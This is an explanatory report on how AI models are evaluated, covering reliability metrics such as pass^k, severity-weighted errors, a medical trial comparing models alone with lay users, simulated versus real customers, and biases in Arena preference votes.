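Since a model's output varies between runs, developers often give it several attempts at each task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

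pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.6 and k = 8, pass@8 is 99.9% and pass^8 is 1.7%.

In practice, nobody knows p. The developer runs a task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts c successes. The usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose three of five runs succeed and k = 2. Five runs make ten pairs, of which three contain two successes and one contains two failures. Pass^2 is therefore 30% and pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed 60% would give 36% for pass^2, and on average that shortcut overestimates the true value. The developer then averages the estimates over all tasks.

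Pass@k suits someone who can easily check answers and discard the bad ones, such as a mathematician with a proof checker or a programmer with reliable tests. A person who asks the same tax question eight times and can't recognise the right answer gets little from a pass@8 of 99.9%.

The operator of a customer-service system can't discard bad attempts, because each one happens to a real customer. If eight customers ask for the same kind of refund, pass^8 is the chance that all eight get it. But the expected number of failures depends only on the single-attempt success rate. If that rate is 60%, four customers in ten will have a bad experience on average, whatever pass^8 is.

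The pass^k metric adds information about how failures are distributed across tasks. A system that always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four has a pass@8 and a pass^8 of 60%. Its operator could automate the six and give the rest to staff, provided someone can tell them apart in advance. If a system instead solves every task 60% of the time, the operator can't safely automate any of them.

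Real systems are somewhere in between. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks and passed 25% of the tasks on all eight attempts. The second figure would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard, and 61% if GPT-4o had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer benchmark that gives each model far more attempts, 20 at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The model talks to a simulated customer and uses the company's software. A program then checks the final records and counts any wrong, missing or extra change as a failure.

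| Model | Single attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of a model's successes that came from tasks it never failed. This share was 71% for Claude Opus 5, 31% for Kimi-K3 and 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. The gap in dependability between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 is therefore much wider than their nine-point gap on single attempts. The order of the models can also change. Among models the researchers had not trained themselves, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20.

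Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but that figure would be of little use to a customer, because many failed attempts ended normally after the model had made valid changes to the records. Neither the customer nor the operator would necessarily know to try again.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has also made a harder version, *𝜏-knowledge*, in which the agent works for a bank and has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2, the best model at the launch in March 2026, succeeded on 25.5% of first attempts, with a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. On the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, leading models routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt.

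These pass^4 results aren't comparable with the pass^20 results above, because pass^k falls or stays level as k rises. A sensible k is the number of times in a row the user needs the task to work. If attempts are independent, a system needs a 99.7% success rate on each one to have a 95% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

Retrying can also be useless. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 equalled its pass^3, so it either passed a task on all three attempts or failed it on all three. On another type, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best reached 11.1%.

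### Averages over different users

Even a dependable success rate is an average over a particular mix of tasks. The table compares the two models with the highest single-attempt scores in the study by Li and colleagues. The last row recalculates the average for a company where 60% of requests are bookings and each of the other four kinds makes up 10%.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
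| Retail | 80.7% | 76.3% |
| Car insurance | 65.8% | 62.7% |
| Travel booking | 50.0% | 68.1% |
| IT support at a bank | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| IT and HR support at a consulting firm | 66.2% | 54.6% |
| All 507 tasks | 66.5% | 65.4% |
| If 60% of requests were bookings | 58.3% | 66.8% |

Claude Opus 5 has the better overall average, though by less than the margin of error, and it leads on four of the five kinds of task. GPT-5.4 is much better at the fifth kind, bookings, which includes changing a hotel reservation. Bookings make up 21% of the benchmark because the researchers wrote about 100 tasks of each kind. If they made up more than about 25%, GPT-5.4 would have the better average. A travel company that chose by the published average would probably pick the worse model for its customers.

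Users can also differ in age, dialect or what they like in an answer. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranked models by having people choose between two at a time. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Rankings within a group use fewer votes, so some of these differences are presumably due to chance.

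### Counting some errors more than others

An error rate counts a misspelt drug name and a dangerous dose equally. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) weights errors in medical advice by their potential harm, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. A system with two severe errors and eight mild ones would get 56 penalty points. Another with one severe error and 14 mild ones would get 38, a better score despite five more errors.

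In that study, the potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A metric that only detects false statements would miss these omissions.

Changing the cost of an error can also change which model comes first. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law and health, and told them that declining to answer was better than being wrong. Their index is

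index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partly right answers and refusals count as zero. The shares of wrong answers in the table follow from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | 4.8 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of all the models, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index. Accuracy is the right measure for someone taking a quiz with no penalty for guessing, but a lawyer who might cite the answer in court needs the index, or a version of it that penalizes wrong answers much more heavily. Among these three models, Claude ranks first if a wrong answer does the user more than roughly 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

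Jackson and colleagues point out that a model refusing every question would score 0 on the index and rank fourth of the 36 models. That is reasonable as a measure of harm avoided, but nobody would want to use such a model.

Models have improved a great deal since then. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a 2026 update from Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that created the test. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and the index (67). Those figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. A user who most needs to avoid mistakes might therefore still prefer Gemini, depending on how many questions it answers correctly.

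In medicine, the preferred model can depend on how much worse it is to give harmful advice than to leave out something important. *IatroBench* (2026) scored both kinds of harm. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful advice and 1.13 for harmful omissions, while Claude Opus averaged 0.16 and 0.79. GPT-5.2 does better overall only if harmful advice counts at least about five times as much as an omission. The grader was also Claude Opus, so a judge from another company would make the comparison more convincing.

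Weighting the parts of an answer by importance makes little difference if models make similar kinds of errors. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts rated how important each part of an answer was. Using these ratings as weights narrowed GPT-5.5 Thinking's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 from 2.5 points to about 1.8, but all three models stayed in the same order.

Some evidence suggests that models with equal error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions, but Ministral's errors became rarer much faster as severity increased. However, the estimates are fragile. The ranking of the models changed considerably when Wang used a coarser severity scale.

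Any weighted average also lets good results on one measure make up for bad results on another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting the measures separately and setting a minimum for each before the tests begin. A bank that did this could reject an agent for making prohibited transfers, however many other tasks it completed.

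## Scores for a model alone and results for people who use it

Someone who asks a language model for advice about a bad headache has to mention the symptoms that matter, pick out the useful part of the reply and act on it. A benchmark usually skips these steps by giving the model a complete, clearly written case and grading its answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". It argues that developers who cite such scores to support a medical chatbot are claiming an ability the benchmark didn't test.

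### A trial with ten medical scenarios

The most detailed test of this gap is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, a cold and bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

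The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Command R+ searches the web before answering. Participants in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose one of five levels of care, and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses. A response counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

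The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |
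| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Command R+ was the most likely to mention a relevant condition in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their answers.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the other group's. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 34.5% means odds of 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives odds of 0.93, which is a success rate of 48%. The controls were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to name a relevant condition. The true success rates of both groups may be slightly lower because 34.5% is an upper limit.

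For a patient, the right level of care matters more than the name of the condition, and using the models did not significantly change how often people chose it correctly. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so they had less correct advice to pass on about the level of care than about the condition.

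### Where the advice got lost

The first loss, from 94.9% to an average of 69%, happened because the models' answers depended on what participants told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

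Two participants described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The paper presents this as an example of inconsistent answers, but only the second participant gave the important detail that the headache had come on suddenly. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache started.

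The second loss happened between the conversation and the final answer. In roughly half or more of the conversations where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

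The scoring rule probably exaggerates this second loss. It gives a point for any match, which favours longer lists, and participants listed fewer conditions than the models had mentioned. The rule may also have raised the models' scores when they answered alone, if they gave long lists. But it can't explain why the control group did better than the people who used models, unless the controls listed more conditions.

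The models made some of the mistakes themselves. In two of the 30 conversations, a model focused on one unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another model recommended that a participant in Britain call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Yet people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the controls to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

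### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then asked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions involving the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They compared each model's accuracy on these questions with the results of the people who had used that model for the matching scenario.

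The models' exam scores were higher than their users' results in 56 of 60 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Some of the exam scores were imprecise, which would have partly weakened the correlation. Only six questions covered tinnitus, for example, so each was worth 17 percentage points. But imprecision would not make the exam scores higher in nearly every comparison.

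The comparison is also weak evidence about choosing between models, because it included only three. It shows that a model's knowledge of a condition poorly predicted whether its users would recognise it.

For the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. The researchers gave it a scenario, told it to use everyday language and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario, for 300 conversations in total. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time. A developer who compared the 60.7% with the control group's result would have concluded that the models were better than a web search, although real people did worse with the models than the control group did without them.

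The simulated patients' results also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. For each model, the researchers fitted a line that predicts people's success on a scenario from the simulated patients' success. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too, on average. The slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for choosing care, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition. Each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so a modest relationship remains possible, but the margins of error rule out a slope close to 1.

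One reason may be that the simulated patients were too alike. Running the same simulated patient ten times is closer to testing one person repeatedly than to testing ten people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

### Newer models and other users

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. The participants were healthy people reading short descriptions of common conditions, without the fear or pain of a real emergency. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using those models will do better too.

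Newer models seem better at judging urgency when they work alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), that figure comes from just four scenarios. When its researchers gave the original test's 60 prompts to six newer models, 81.8% of the answers fell within the range doctors had accepted.

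Wording and format affected those scores too. Four of the six models were 4 to 13 points more accurate when only the answer format was changed from free text. When the cases were rewritten in more natural language, errors on sparse descriptions shifted towards underestimating urgency. Bean's participants often gave sparse descriptions, so a model that does well on the original prompts could still reassure someone who needs urgent care.

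Trials with medically trained users have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians who used a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians had the facts of each case and knew which ones mattered, so the model probably helped them so little because of how they used its suggestions.

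However, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a similar experiment with 68 students, in which access to a model made a large difference. Students with access put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The students had much more to gain than the physicians because they did badly without help. Unlike most patients, they also had enough training to understand a written case and judge the model's reply.

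How the model presents its advice also seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats for physicians reading medical images. Physicians with a model's advice did better overall than those without, but the gains from the standard answer (5.0 percentage points) and from a list of possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were each small enough to be due to chance.

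*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, tests this idea on the public. It began recruiting 220 adults in July 2026 and is due to finish in July 2027. Both groups use GPT-4o, but in one group the model must first ask about the person's symptoms, then list the possible conditions, how likely each is and what care to seek, always in the same layout. Because both groups use the same model, any difference in results should come from how it communicates.

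A much larger trial finished in July 2025. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare a chatbot with an ordinary internet search. The university does not seem to have published the results, which would be the best available check on the British finding.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of a chatbot designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults. Users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. The study didn't measure whether the appointments went better.

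### When people make up for a weaker model

People can also improve on what a model does alone. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) tested models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters that look up documents before answering questions. The larger models did better when working alone. When people used the models to find the answers, accuracy was higher than when the models worked alone, and the gap between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions closed. On some questions, people did better with the smallest model than with the largest.

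A company that chose by the models' scores alone would have paid for the largest model without getting more accurate answers from its staff. The benchmark ranking still partly held, since the smallest model had the lowest overall accuracy even with people's help. The results probably differ from those of the medical trial partly because of the task. Someone searching documents can often see that an answer doesn't address the question and ask again, whereas a patient may be unable to recognize a wrong diagnosis.

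Users also differ in how much a model helps them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but skill at solving problems alone was only moderately correlated with skill at working with AI. People who were better at understanding what others know and think got better replies from the models, while being better at solving the problems alone made no such difference. This fits the first loss in the medical trial, because users have to realise what the model doesn't know before they can tell it.

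The same paper reanalysed data from an experiment in which people received AI advice but could not discuss it with the AI. They gained nothing from the advice on questions the AI got wrong. A benchmark could measure the benefit of using a model directly by reporting how many percentage points the model adds to the score people get on their own, which *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* calls "AI synergy".

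### Simulated customers

Trials with hundreds of people take months, so many conversation benchmarks use a simulated user, which is a language model playing the person. The pass^k results for customer-service agents all came from conversations with simulated customers, each with a written goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That 9-point difference is as large as many gaps between competing agents. If a leaderboard changes its simulated customer, its new scores are therefore not comparable with its old ones.

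The researchers then had people play the customers. They measured each task's difficulty by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, and chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of the tasks with the same agent.

To measure how well the simulation matched people, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a statistic called expected calibration error:

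error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers at that level, and wᵢ is the level's share of the human conversations. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time, a gap of 30.8 points. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with Americans 39.0% of the time, a gap of 21 points. The gap averaged 25.9 points over these two levels and 15.1 points over all six.

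An overall average would have hidden most of this, because the underestimates and overestimates largely cancel out. The tasks are spread evenly across simulated success rates from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average is 50%, only about five points above the agent's 45.2% success rate with Americans.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row. The task would then count as impossible, and the agent would seem to do surprisingly well on it with people, even if the simulated customers had behaved exactly like real ones. This can't explain the overestimate at the 60% level, but that level contains only three tasks.

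### Dialect, age and country

The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. They recruited Black Americans who said they spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and white Americans who said they spoke Standard American English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
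| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of AAVE. The difference in success between the groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A shop that relied on the simulation would have no warning that its agent served some customers much worse than others.

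The gap between the dialects was widest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, but only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. Differences in success between countries were not significant. Small differences in calibration error also mean little, because a group of 40 people would have an error of roughly 5 by chance even if the simulation were perfect.

The study can't show that dialect caused the lower success rate, because the two American groups also differed in race and participants reported their own dialect. The agent's errors are some evidence about the cause. It chose the right action but got the details wrong in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. The agent may have misunderstood what people wrote, or people may have given it different details.

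### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customers in all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, up to 77.8%. A company that trusted the highest figure would expect the agent to fail with 22% of customers, but it failed with 36% of the people in the study.

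The simulated customers were easier to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. A person might begin by saying only that they need help with a return, while a simulated customer tends to give a name, an email address and an order number at once. People also complained more openly when something went wrong.

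Zhou and colleagues combined such differences into an index from 0 to 100. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

For short messages, GPT-4o's similarity to people is 100 × 2 × 1.0/30.0, or about 7. The index averages six scores. Four are for behaviour, one is for how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent match people's, and one is based on calibration error. The best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with one another in the same way, scored 92.7.

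This index isn't necessarily the best guide for choosing a simulator. Calibration error matters most to a developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed, but it makes up only a sixth of the index. On the percentage scale used by Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-4o's error was 9.6, close to the 8.1 between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had an error of 17.2 but a higher index, because its behaviour was more like people's in other ways. A simulated customer can therefore be unrealistically polite and still give a reasonable estimate of success.

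Simulated customers are less useful for finding out how a conversation felt to people. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more humanlike than people did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. Even the results of τ-bench's automatic check of the records often differed from people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. People could have missed mistakes in the records, but some of the benchmark's tasks also have known faults, so both the check and people's judgments can be wrong.

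Attempts to make the simulators more realistic have had little success so far. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some habits improved, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or behave like humans scored below the best general-purpose models.

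Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated customers for broad, repeatable comparisons. They advise developers to keep the simulated customers from revealing everything at once, and to report behaviour, task success and ratings separately. People should then complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, so that developers can check whether the agents rank in the same order as they did with simulated customers. If developers also use human conversations to improve a simulator, they should test it on conversations they didn't use to improve it.

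Anyone choosing between agents most needs to know whether simulated customers rank them in the same order as real people do. Neither study tested this, because each had people talk to only one agent. If simulated customers raised every agent's score by ten points, the best agent would still rank first. The scores would mislead a buyer, though, if some agents were particularly good with polite customers who supply all the facts.

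### People playing a part

The people in these studies were also playing roles, following written instructions about an order they had not placed or an illness they did not have. Their behavior is therefore an imperfect standard for judging simulated users.

People playing customers may do worse than real customers would. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of the people may have forgotten part of their instructions. A real customer is less likely to forget why they contacted the shop, and one who changes their mind halfway through can still get what they want. Participants in the medical trial similarly had to find the important symptom in a page of text, whereas a patient can feel where the pain is.

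But written instructions also make the task easier by giving everyone a clear goal. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often turn to AI before they know what they want and work it out along the way. Someone who asks how to be more productive, for instance, may be burnt out. Most multi-turn benchmarks leave out facts that the user could supply if asked, but treat the user's goal as settled. Clarifying questions can recover a missing order number, but may not help someone who has not yet decided what to ask for.

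Nobody can tell from these studies which effect is larger. Testing medical chatbots on people with real symptoms would help, but it would expose those people to the models' mistakes. Bean and colleagues therefore want models to succeed with people working from written scenarios before researchers run more realistic trials.

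## User votes, satisfaction and perceived benefit

Automatic metrics, LLM judges and simulated customers are all substitutes for real users. When they fail, the natural alternative is to ask real users or watch what they do. Many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some ask users to choose between two answers. Companies also measure how often people return and how long they stay. In an A/B test, they give a new version to a small share of users and compare those users' ratings and behaviour with everyone else's.

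Liking an answer, being helped by it and endorsing it on reflection are different things. Someone who asks a chatbot to write an angry message to their sister might like the draft, but sending it could make the quarrel worse. Or the sister might give in, and the sender might still wish a month later that they had written something kinder. A thumbs-up or a vote straight after the answer is evidence that the user liked it. To find out whether it helped, researchers need to measure an outcome, such as time saved or a correct decision, and compare it with what people manage without the model. To find out whether the user endorses it, they need to ask later, once the user knows the consequences.

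Return visits and time spent are harder to interpret. People may return to a product because it helps them or only because it pleases them, and a long session can mean either interest or trouble getting an answer.

### From votes to a ranking

The best-known source of head-to-head votes is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a request and get answers from two unnamed models. They vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and see the models' names only after voting. Arena claims tens of millions of visitors a month, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Arena's latest funding.

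Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which describes each language model's strength with a single number. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, then

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. By this formula, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists the standings for the first week of September 2026, with Claude Fable 5 first at 1,507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second at 1,505. That two-point lead corresponds to 50.3% of the votes and is smaller than the margins of error, which were four to five points. All of the top ten had at least 1,492 points, so Claude Fable 5 would win only about 52% of the votes against the tenth model. Someone choosing among these ten would do better to look at price, or at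 results on their own kind of work.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings that give each model a single number on 1.8 million Arena votes, and found that they make contests between closely related models look too even. When two versions of a model give nearly the same answer, people decide on the few details that differ, and their votes favour one version more consistently than the ratings predict. On votes held back for testing, the predicted odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the error matters mainly to developers comparing a new version of a model with the old one.

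### Voters become harder to please

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every model's rating would not change the results. The ranking shows which answers people prefer but not whether any of them is good enough. The "both are bad" votes contain some information about that, but the usual calculation treats them as ties, counting each one as half a win for each model.

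Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied those votes separately, using 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For the fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

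The most likely explanation is that better models raised people's standards. People may also have made harder requests. Chen and colleagues controlled for several difficulty labels, but they couldn't directly check whether requests got harder because the published votes don't include the text of the requests.

A company that tracks thumbs-up rates could easily misread such a trend and conclude that an unchanged chatbot had got worse or that an improved one had stayed the same. Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though, based on the ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would beat a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. One way to correct for this is to keep some old models in the test as a fixed reference. When the researchers used other models to estimate the monthly drift and subtracted it, the average trend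 fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Confident wording hides errors

People can vote only on what they notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), one group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, and another group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating by an estimated 0.95 points, but a factual error lowered it by only 0.35. A refusal is easier to notice than a factual error, which takes work to check.

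The researchers then told models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and checked a sample of the answers. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall rating (0.68), though this alone can't show that confident wording caused the higher ratings.

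The models were from 2023, and the crowdworkers had no personal stake in the answers. Users who know the subject would catch more mistakes. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and they would have about as much trouble catching mistakes as the crowdworkers did.

### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, Arena's researchers tried to separate how a model writes from what it writes. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, they added terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. In rating points, this amounts to

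chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − s)/400))

where s is the advantage that A gets from its style. The measure of length is the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a published coefficient of 0.249, while none of the others exceeded 0.031. An answer one standard deviation longer on this measure gained the equivalent of about 43 rating points, or 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models. With the style terms included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Style control has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025.

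Arena also had a language model classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emojis lowered the rank of Grok-3 and of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. Anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank would have received a different model, because Meta did not release the experimental version to the public. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

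*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these preferences persist. In autumn 2026, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots' answers in blind votes. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, rising from 57% when the lengths were similar to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Without style control, NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same base model, led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 to 1,161. With style control, the two were nearly level, at 1,094 and 1,095.

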